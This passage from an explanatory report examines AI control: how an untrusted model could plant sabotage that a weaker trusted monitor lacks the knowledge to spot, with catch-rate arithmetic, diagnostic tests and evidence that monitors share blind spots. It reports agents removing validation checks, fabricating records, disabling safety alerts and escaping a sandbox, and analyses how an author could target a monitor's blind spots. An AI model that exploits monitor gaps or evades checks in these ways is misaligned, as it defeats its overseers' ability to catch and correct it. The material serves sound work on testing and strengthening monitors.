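# Sabotage that exploits knowledge a weaker monitor lacks

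## Why a weaker model is set to check a stronger one

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, and the checking model may know less than the one it checks. The stronger model could then sabotage the work in ways that the weaker one lacks the knowledge to recognise.

Building inspection offers a parallel. Some wood preservatives contain copper, which corrodes plain steel screws, so an outdoor deck that combines the two can work loose after some years. An inspector who does not know this will measure the joists, lean on the railing, find every screw tight and pass the deck. Even a careful inspection that took twice as long would not change his decision, and he will pass every other deck with the same flaw. Most builders who make this mistake probably do not know about the corrosion either. But a builder who does know, and who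 has noticed that the inspector does not, could use the cheaper steel screws at every site in the district.

Something similar can happen when one model reviews another's code. Suppose a model writes a billing program and a smaller model decides whether it can be used. The company's contracts require halves to be rounded up, but the program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and so turns 2.5 into 2. A reviewer that applies only the rule taught in school, that halves round up, judges the line correct and accepts the program.

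The author is the model whose work is being reviewed, and the monitor is the weaker model that reads the work and accepts or flags it. People can fill either role. Sabotage is deliberate harm an author does through work it presents as honest. The rounding line could be sabotage or a mistake, and the monitor misses it either way.

Monitors already do much of the checking inside AI companies. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the routine. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, do internal work that includes safety research and training new models. A separate model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers then judge the flagged cases. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, cites a researcher's view that agents generate too much activity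 for humans to monitor without more AI. The reviewers see little beyond what the monitor flags, so a flaw that the monitor accepts will probably go into use.

### Trusted and untrusted models

A developer uses an older or smaller model as the monitor because its newest and most capable model, though it knows more, is also the one whose aims are least certain. That model may be scheming, that is, pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A second copy of the model that wrote the work would have all of the author's knowledge, but if the author is scheming, the copy may be too, and it could recognise the flaw and accept the work anyway. A model is called trusted if the developer judges it unlikely to be scheming, usually because it is less capable, and untrusted if the developer cannot rule scheming out.

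A weaker model is easier to trust as a monitor because scheming is difficult. A schemer has to recognise when it is being tested, behave well during tests, and keep its aims out of whatever its overseers read. Newer models are better at the part of this that researchers can observe. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute summarises a May 2026 report, notes that frontier models (the most capable of their time) increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the results that justified confidence in the older model may not be enough to justify confidence in its successor.

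The adjustment does not always make the model look better. In one study that OpenAI describes, models that tended strongly to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. Tests of the newest models are therefore still somewhat informative, but harder for a developer to interpret.

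Calling a model "trusted" is still a judgement, and the methods for making it are immature. In a list of research directions, AISI calls for "trustedness evaluations" to assess how likely a model is to scheme. In the same item, it calls for improving trusted monitors' skills, including detecting security vulnerabilities, in effect acknowledging that a model can be safe to rely on and still not know enough for the job.

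Much of the theoretical literature assumes that the monitor is weaker than the model it checks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the field's aim as enabling "weaker but trustworthy" systems, whether people or smaller models, to constrain stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the monitored model is more capable, since a developer with a trusted model stronger than the monitored one would not need oversight.

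Not every monitor now in use is weaker than the model it checks. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators test two separate claims, that the monitors would detect misbehaviour and that the monitors are trusted. A frontier monitor has more knowledge than a weaker one but is less trusted, so a developer unwilling to give up trust is left with the weaker monitor.

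### A general gap and a particular one

The capability gap between author and monitor is the general difference in their ability. It is easily confused with a knowledge gap, which is a particular fact or skill that the author has but the monitor lacks and would need to recognise a flaw.

Engels and colleagues put numbers on ability with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. They have models play oversight games against each other and give each model one rating as the overseer, E_G, and another as the adversary, E_H. The overseer's chance of winning is

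p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

so that an overseer whose rating is 400 points below its opponent's should win one game in eleven. They keep these ratings apart from a rating of general ability, because general ability does not convert into skill at a given task at a steady rate: below some level it adds nothing, then skill rises with it, and above some further level the gains stop.

A rating of this sort predicts how many contests the monitor will win, but not which flaws it will miss, because that depends on what the monitor knows. A monitor far behind the author in general ability may happen to know the one fact a review requires, even if a monitor close behind the author doesn't. Researchers can test whether a monitor missed a flaw for lack of a fact by supplying the fact and seeing whether the monitor then catches the flaw.

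The knowledge a weaker monitor lacks falls roughly into four kinds. The first is the rules of a programming language, such as how Python rounds halves, which determine what a line of code does. The second is rare inputs, such as a date of 29 February, where a program that nearly always works gives a wrong result. The third is security details, which explain why code that does its ordinary job correctly may still let an intruder in. The fourth is specialist facts from outside programming, such as that a drug dose suitable for most adults is too high for a patient with failing kidneys.

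### What the monitor reads, and what it reports

A monitor can read an agent's actions (its outputs and tool use), its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes while it works), or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a multilayered system that ends in a human response. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript.

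A monitor's lack of knowledge matters less when it can read the stronger model's reasoning. If that model writes that it intends harm, the monitor can flag the work without understanding the flaw. But this help is unreliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and many others, recommends reading such text but acknowledges that the method, like every other known form of oversight, misses some misbehaviour. There may also be less reasoning to read. Mills reports OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was not intended. When there is little reasoning text, the monitor has to judge the work itself, so its knowledge matters more.

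The monitor usually reports a suspicion score, and the developer treats work as suspicious if the score reaches a set threshold. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, monitors read a transcript and returned a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the run deserved a flag. METR set the threshold separately for each pairing of monitor and agent, so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs METR knew to be innocent. For one pairing the threshold was 0.12, and the monitor missed a run that deserved a flag because it gave that run a score of 0.03.

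Two rates describe how well such a monitor performs. The catch rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of flawed work that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

Suppose an author submits 1,000 sound pieces of work and 20 flawed ones, and the developer sets the monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor then flags 50 sound pieces. If it also flags 16 of the flawed ones, its catch rate is 80%. The human reviewers receive 66 flags, about a quarter of them justified, and four flawed pieces go into use.

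If all 20 flaws depend on one fact that the monitor lacks, and nothing else gives them away, the flawed pieces receive the same spread of scores as the sound ones, and the monitor flags them at the same rate of 5%. On average it catches one and accepts 19. Lowering the threshold enough to catch ten of the 20 would also flag about 500 sound pieces. This is a limiting case, since a real flaw may look slightly odd for some other reason and so score somewhat higher.

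Developers can also adjust the level of caution as they go. In the method of Overman and Bayati, several overseers score each action that the stronger model proposes, and the method penalises an action according to how far its scores depart from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty. If it is too low, harmful actions go through, and if it is too high the agent does hardly any work. After each step the method updates the weight:

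new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the loss observed at that step, α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below α in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof concerns observed losses, however. If nobody recognises a flaw, the record shows ℓ = 0 and the rule relaxes its caution. The guarantee is therefore valuable for harms that come to light soon after the action, and much less so for a flaw that lies unnoticed in accepted work.

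### Whether present models would do this

The evidence is unsettled on whether today's models would exploit a monitor's ignorance unprompted, which is a separate question from whether the monitor would notice. In its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports that its audits found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that, after agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system, OpenAI said in October 2026 it was still assessing whether such cases indicated a wider propensity to avoid monitoring. None of these cases establishes that a model chose a flaw because its monitor lacked the knowledge to see it.

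The second question can be studied before the first is answered. A tester can put known flaws into pieces of work and count how many a monitor catches, whatever the author's real inclinations. The result is useful even if no model ever schemes, because a monitor that lacks a fact will also miss honest mistakes that it would need that fact to spot. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) expects monitoring to detect mistakes, among other things, and says of many monitoring techniques that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

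In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by AISI on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that developers cannot yet guarantee that their strongest models will always behave as intended. AISI tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour in pre-release tests of frontier models, and found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

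In the summary of its May report, which drew on 25 expert interviews, AISI judged that existing monitoring techniques largely work well for today's systems but rest on foundations that are likely to erode. OpenAI's results support the first part of that judgement. It replayed the record of an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. According to Business Today, the expanded monitoring system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But a sandbox escape is conspicuous, and a monitor can recognise it without the kind of knowledge needed to spot a subtle flaw in a billing program.

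## What it means for a monitor to lack knowledge

A monitor that accepts the faulty billing program may never have learned how Python rounds. It may also know the rule but not think of it, not have seen the contract that says how to round, or have noticed the problem and thought it trivial. In each case, the developer's records show a low suspicion score and an accepted program. Only a missing fact or skill is a knowledge gap, and a remedy for one kind of miss may not help with another.

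### Four reasons for a miss

In the rounding example, the monitor lacks knowledge of the rounding rule. A second reading won't help, so the developer has to supply the rule or pass the review to someone who knows it.

Suppose a program divides a shop's daily takings by its number of customers. If asked, the monitor could correctly answer that dividing by zero makes a program fail, but its review misses the case of a day with no customers. The monitor already has the fact, so prompting it to use the fact matters more than supplying it again. Including a question in every review, such as what happens when a count is zero, would probably be enough.

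A monitor may also lack knowledge because it wasn't given a file it needs. A program that saves customers' names can look fine to anyone who doesn't know that the company's database cuts off entries after 20 characters. If that limit appears only in a settings file that the monitor never received, even a much more knowledgeable model would miss the flaw, so the remedy is to give the monitor the file.

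A missing document can have a large effect. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had language models explain why a rule system had refused a request, and measured how often an explanation cited facts whose change could reverse the refusal. On refusals with several grounds, Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study, cited such facts 97% of the time with the policy text and 58% without it. On American public-housing rules, its rate fell from 100% to 15%. A monitor that can neither see nor remember a rule is in much the same position, although Gemma was writing explanations rather than checking them.

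Finally, a monitor can notice a flaw and give it too little weight. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the marking of Thai bar-exam essays. One answer reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the good-faith exception that decided the case. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote that the citation was missing, but still placed the answer in the tier for a correct result with acceptable reasoning. One human examiner gave the answer minimal credit because of the omission, while another was about as lenient as the model. GPT-5.4 Pro needed an instruction on how heavily to penalize the omission. A monitor's developer can give such instructions, or lower the threshold for flagging and accept more false alarms.

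### The hint test and the reference test

To find out why a monitor missed a flaw, a tester should begin with the monitor's written review and a list of the material it was given. If the review mentions the flaw, the problem is the score. If a necessary file is missing from the list, the tester can give it to the monitor and run the review again. Two experiments then help to distinguish a monitor that lacks a fact from one that knows the fact but didn't think of it.

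The hint test shows the monitor where to look without telling it what is there:

1. The tester collects flawed pieces that the monitor accepted, and sound pieces that closely resemble them.
2. The monitor reviews all of them again in fresh sessions, without a hint, so that the tester knows how often it flags each kind anyway.
3. The monitor reviews them once more with a neutral pointer to the same place in every piece, such as a request to explain how one line treats every possible amount.
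4. The tester compares the catch rate and the false-alarm rate with and without the pointer.

A hint used to test whether a monitor knows a fact must not contain that fact. For example, a tester who asks whether Python rounds 2.5 to 2 has revealed the rule and can no longer tell whether the monitor already knew it.

The reference test supplies the missing fact or a correct answer:

1. The tester uses the same flawed and sound pieces.
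2. The monitor receives the fact with every piece, but no statement about whether the piece is flawed.
3. In a separate run it receives a true but irrelevant fact, in case any additional text makes it more suspicious.
4. The tester again compares both rates.

| Test | What the monitor does | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Flags the flawed pieces and accepts the sound ones | It knew the fact but did not think of it |
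| Hint | Flags flawed and sound pieces alike | It took the hint as a sign of trouble; its knowledge remains unknown |
| Hint | Still accepts the flawed pieces | It probably lacks the fact, or cannot apply it; the reference test comes next |
| Reference, after a failed hint | Flags the flawed pieces and accepts the sound ones | It lacked the fact |
| Reference | Flags flawed and sound pieces alike | The reference made it suspicious without helping it to judge |
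| Reference | Still accepts the flawed pieces | It disbelieved the fact, could not apply it, or lacks something else as well |

The sound programs matter because pointing to a line suggests that something is wrong with it. Suppose a monitor flags 2 of 20 flawed programs in open review, and 16 once the tester points to the flawed line. If it also flags 15 of 20 sound programs when the tester points to the corresponding line, it is mostly inferring a flaw from the hint. If it flags only one or two of the sound programs, the tester can conclude that it knew the rule and probably missed the flaws in open review through inattention.

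### How a correct answer changes a judge's verdicts

The best-known reference-test experiment studied judges, the usual name for language models that grade other models' answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge can grade an answer to a question that it cannot answer itself. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and added 160 new ones on business and finance, with reference answers that human experts had written or corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts graded each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

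One of the new questions concerns a two-year telephone lease that starts in April, with $3,000 due at once and two later payments of $9,000 each. The correct expense for the first calendar year is $7,875, because the simplified accounting treatment spreads the $21,000 evenly over the lease and nine of its 24 months fall in that year. A judge that doesn't know this treatment could easily accept $3,000, the amount the company paid that year.

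Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded the answers with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human one. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The revised version of the paper gives these values for answers graded one at a time:

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human |
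|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges were close to chance on questions they could not answer themselves, and Yi was weak both on those and on questions it could answer. A reference written by the judge itself helped little, as expected, because it contains the same error. With a human-written reference, every judge scored between 0.56 and 0.81. The pattern was similar when the judges had to choose the better of two answers. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, the human reference raised its score from 0.30 to 0.83.

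The rise from one reference to another is better evidence than the gap between the two groups of questions. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in a group, and the questions a judge fails are probably harder to grade for other reasons too. But the rise was measured on the same questions, so difficulty can't explain it. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human references once people had confirmed they were correct.

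This is not quite a pure test for a missing fact. The references contained full worked solutions, so they would also have helped a judge that knew the accounting rule but made an arithmetic error. The answers contained unintentional mistakes rather than planted flaws, and kappa combines misses and false alarms in one number. The judges date from 2024, and newer models will be able to answer more of the questions. That moves the boundary between what a judge can and cannot grade, but I would be surprised if it removed the boundary.

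Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured the two rates separately and found a less regular link between solving and checking. Across 15 models, a checker's ability to solve problems made little difference to how well it checked easy ones. On medium problems, checking improved in step with solving ability, and on hard problems the relation was no longer linear. They also linked false alarms to mistakes checkers made when trying to solve the problem themselves. A monitor that lacks knowledge may therefore reject sound work as well as accept flawed work.

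A tester also has to check the reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. Judges that received wrong references rejected more correct answers, and sometimes did worse than with no reference.

### When a leading question finds the flaw

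Arunkumar V comes closest to measuring a model that misses a problem in open review but recognises it when asked directly. In one case, a housing authority refuses a family for two separate reasons, that its assets exceed the limit and that it owns a suitable home. The explanation mentions only the assets, so the family could reduce them, apply again and be refused again.

Three judges rated 2,800 such explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two marks. They rated a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one only about 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna rated the helpful one higher 97% of the time, compared with 67% for Qwen3.8-27B, the weaker judge. Asking directly whether the explanation would work was therefore much less useful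 with the weaker judge.

The contrast overstates how much Luna had missed, because the reasons were mostly true and judging them true was correct. A fairer comparison is with a separate run in which Luna rated only the overall quality of each explanation. In that run, it ranked the helpful explanation higher 89% of the time, so the direct question raised that rate by about eight percentage points.

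Since these percentages compare good explanations with bad ones, a judge couldn't raise them by finding fault with everything. It could raise a simple count of catches that way, such as the one in Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Zhang gave judges a full reference and an answer that covered only half of it. When GPT-4.1 was told to check each claim in the answer, it recognised 16% of the half-answers as incomplete, because everything they stated was true. When it was told to look for each of the reference's claims in the answer, it recognised 87%. It had the same documents both times, so it had missed the omissions for lack of an instruction to look for them.

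The judges also accepted at least 94% of the complete answers under every instruction, but those answers were exact copies of the reference. When Zhang used fuller answers that a model had written, the instruction to look for omissions led the judges to flag most of them. Nobody had confirmed that these answers were complete, so some of the flags may have been justified. A hint test therefore needs sound controls that look like real work and that someone has checked.

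### When a monitor has the rule and does not use it

A monitor may repeat a rule from the reference and then accept a line that breaks it. The tester can check for this by asking it to work out one case. If it states that Python rounds halves to the nearest even number but then rounds 2.5 to 3, it lacks the skill to apply the rule. That is still a knowledge gap, but giving the monitor the rule again won't close it. The monitor may need worked examples, or a tool that runs the code and shows the result.

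A small model may be unable to grade a response reliably even when it is given the correct answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response to grade. On 1,000 hard cases, where five strong models had split three to two, the best judges were right 87.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 43.2%. A judge that rejected every response would have scored 70.9%. If a monitor of that size still misses a flaw during the reference test, the tester learns little about whether the monitor knows the subject.

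Other judges understand the reference and overrule it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, a follow-up to the work on references, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped correct reference answers for wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly disappeared when the swapped answer matched what a judge already believed, so the judges could evidently follow the instruction, but many graded by their own belief instead.

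Overruling the references was partly justified, since they were false. A monitor that wrongly believes Python rounds halves up would be overruling a true reference. This seems to be uncommon with ordinary references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error, in which the judge had set the reference aside. A tester can check for the problem by asking the monitor, before it gives its verdict, whether it accepts the supplied fact.

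### Hidden messages, collusion and persuasion

Some failures of monitoring don't depend on ignorance of the subject. Two models might exchange hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and a monitor could understand everything in the text about billing and still miss the message. In collusion, the monitor recognises the flaw and accepts the work anyway, which is the worry about using a second copy of the author as the monitor. Persuasion can sway a monitor that has all the relevant facts. Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier findings that the length, tone and order of answers strongly influence a judge's grades.

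Collusion also limits the two tests. A colluding monitor could accept a flaw in open review, then flag it once a hint or reference showed that the tester already knew about it. Its results would look like those of an honest monitor that had been inattentive or uninformed, so the developer can rely on the tests only if there are other reasons to trust the monitor.

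## Why missing knowledge produces the same miss every time

A knowledge gap can make a monitor miss every flaw of one kind, and an author that knows of the gap could choose its flaws accordingly. That danger depends on four premises:

1. What a monitor does not know stays the same from one check to the next.
2. The author can tell what the monitor does not know.
3. Some flaw of that kind would serve the author's aim in the task at hand.
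4. No other check catches the flaw.

If all four hold, the monitor's measured catch rate on ordinary mistakes poorly predicts how much sabotage it would catch.

### Where the argument could fail

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that do not change between reviews, so gaps in its knowledge should persist. Some of its errors clearly do. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and drew 15 more answers to each, with some randomness in the wording. They called an error self-consistent when all 15 answers meant the same as the original wrong one.

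But models also vary from run to run. In *Needles and haystacks*, a test by the security company Semgrep with eight attempts per model, Qwen 3.6 picked out the faulty function only once. When it received that function by itself, six of its eight attempts matched the two best frontier models. It could evidently recognise the flaw, but usually didn't look in the right place. The company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 vulnerabilities, and PentesterLab (2026), discussing that test, even considers such variation an advantage in a search for flaws. Another run can find a flaw that an earlier one overlooked through inattention. But the argument only requires some misses to persist. DeepSeek's model failed all eight attempts even with the isolated function, five with a wrong answer and three with an empty one.

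An author may not be able to tell where the gaps are. It may not know which model reviews its work, and it can't infer which facts a model lacks from the model's general weakness. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the security company AISLE tested eight models, including small ones, on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase its Mythos model. Given the relevant code, all eight caught the flaw, so an author that had expected weaker models to miss it would have been wrong.

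An author could still make a good guess at a monitor's gaps if models tend to fail in the same places. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that chooses among permitted answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may reflect unstated grading conventions rather than missing facts, so this is only indirect evidence that an author could predict a monitor's gaps. A developer can make prediction harder by not revealing which model is the monitor or what it has flagged.

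Even a known gap may be useless in the task at hand. For example, a monitor's ignorance of drug doses doesn't help an author sabotage a billing program. But if one task in 200 offers a suitable flaw, an author that works on 10,000 tasks gets 50 opportunities. The premise is also more plausible for broad aims than for narrow ones. Almost any error that spoils a result would serve a model trying to slow down research, whereas a model trying to obtain one particular file would need a much more specific flaw.

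The monitor is rarely the only check. Running the billing program on an amount of 2.5 would show that it returns 2, even if nobody on the team knew why. But somebody has to think of testing that amount and know that the contract requires 3. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and accepted each only after it passed 200 random tests. One part of the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked for an angle of 0 degrees at one of the points but missed that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line, and the mistake still passed the tests. Knight and Leveson attribute it to a lack of understanding of geometry, and suggest that testing may remove individual slips more readily than common misconceptions.

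A second AI check may have the same gap as the first. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated passing uncertain verdicts to another judge, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds. A further check helps most if it doesn't depend on knowledge the monitor lacks.

### Average and worst-case catch rates

Suppose that flaws come in 100 equally common kinds. A monitor catches 95 of these kinds 95% of the time. The other five are blind spots, in which it catches only 2% of flaws, and 2% is also its false-alarm rate. For flaws that arise at random, its catch rate is

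0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 90%.

The catch rate is 2% against an author that always chooses a blind spot. The 90% figure assumes that each kind turns up equally often, and a saboteur has no reason to choose evenly among them. A developer that tested the monitor on ordinary bugs would record about 90%, and testing it on more of them would only make that estimate more precise.

An author's knowledge of the monitor will usually be imperfect. If it hits a blind spot half the time and otherwise chooses a kind of flaw that the monitor knows, the monitor catches

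0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 95% = 48.5%.

Uncertainty about the monitor thus raises the catch rate from 2% to a little over 48%. That could strongly deter a schemer, since it may lose its position if it is caught once. If the author made a fresh guess for each of five flawed pieces, all five would pass only about 4% of the time.

A developer shouldn't rely on that 4%, because guesses about the same monitor tend to be right or wrong together. If all five flaws are of one kind, the author is either right about the monitor every time or wrong every time, and the chance that all five pass is about 45%. The author's uncertainty protects the monitor mainly at the first attempt, because if the first flaw passes, the guess behind it was probably right.

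### Why a second look may find nothing new

Two monitors can each catch 50% of flaws on a single look and differ only when they look at the same flaw repeatedly. If the first monitor's looks are independent, the chance that five looks all miss a flaw is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five looks catch about 97% of flaws. If the second monitor always catches the flaws it can recognise but lacks the knowledge to recognise half the kinds of flaw, five looks still catch only 50%.

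Most monitors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the monitor in the 100-kind example reads every piece five times and sends it to a human if any reading raises a flag. It now catches practically every flaw of the 95 kinds it knows, and the average catch rate the developer sees rises from 90% to more than 95%. The catch rate in its blind spots rises from 2% to about 10%, but if its flags there are random, its false-alarm rate rises just as much. Human reviewers then receive nearly five times as many false alarms, and the monitor is still no better at telling blind-spot flaws from sound work.

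Repetition is more useful for finding blind spots than for closing them. If a tester plants one flaw of each kind, this monitor misses about ten, roughly five by chance and five in its blind spots. On a second look, it will catch nearly all the chance misses. The remaining misses are the ones worth investigating with a hint test and then a reference test.

A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, though developers sometimes treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reviews several results that are evidence of this problem. Ding (2026) drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and found that, on difficult science questions where more than 80% of the answers agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which checks for errors by measuring how much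 a model's answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 at detecting ordinary errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, which the model repeats across its answers. Larger models made self-consistent errors at least as often as smaller ones.

Letting the model reason for longer may not help either. In the paper's own experiment, which compared repeated answers from a model with fixed weights, reasoning made errors more consistent. All these models were answering questions rather than reviewing work, but a review often depends on the answer to such a question, for instance what a rounding function returns for 2.5.

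### Whether a panel of different monitors helps

If one model keeps missing the same things, a developer could have several different models read the same work. Software engineers have long tried a similar method called N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. This should make the system very reliable, provided that the programs fail independently.

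Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test that assumption. The students came from two universities and were told not to discuss the work. Their 27 programs ran on a million inputs, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

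About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of these critics had described it inaccurately, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

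Eckhardt and Lee, two theorists of software reliability, explained why separate development does not guarantee independent failures: some parts of a problem invite the same mistake from everyone. The same reasoning applies to monitors. Let θ be the chance that a monitor misses a given kind of flaw. If two monitors find the same kinds difficult, the chance that both miss a random flaw is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

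where E is the average over all kinds of flaw and Var is the variance, a measure of how unevenly the misses are spread. In the 100-kind example the average miss rate is 9.65%. Independence would have both monitors miss 0.9% of random flaws, but if they have the same five blind spots they both miss 5%.

A second monitor with different blind spots is much more valuable. The table shows how two monitors would perform if a flag from either were enough.

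| Blind spots of the two monitors | Catch rate, random flaws | Catch rate, best-chosen flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 95.0% | 4.0% |
| One the same, four different | 98.4% | 4.0% |
| All five different | 99.3% | 95.1% |

A single blind spot shared by all the monitors barely changes how much their errors overlap on average, but it leaves the panel almost defenceless against an author that knows about it. A panel's usefulness against sabotage therefore depends less on the general overlap in errors than on whether the monitors still share any blind spot the author can exploit.

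### How much models' errors overlap

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI. The new experiment produced 48 acceptable programs from different combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Across a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

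Majority voting among three programs still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, partly because the other programs outvoted a few very bad ones. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed only 419 times. But voting couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared. The most common shared mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller. Programs written by different agents in different languages made this mistake.

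A developer can't get much diversity by rewording the prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the prompt or the programming language.

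These experiments count failures in programs, while a monitor fails by giving a wrong verdict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the monitor's case because it compares models' answers to questions. In one collection of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even if they came from different companies. When one model's answers were used to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

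Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions, so plain agreement exaggerates their similarity. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

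where the expected agreement is what unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after allowance for how accurate those models were. Goel and colleagues warn that AI oversight could therefore acquire common blind spots.

For panels in particular, the most direct evidence is Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked judges to choose the better of two answers. They express the value of a panel as the number of independent judges that would supply as much evidence:

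n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

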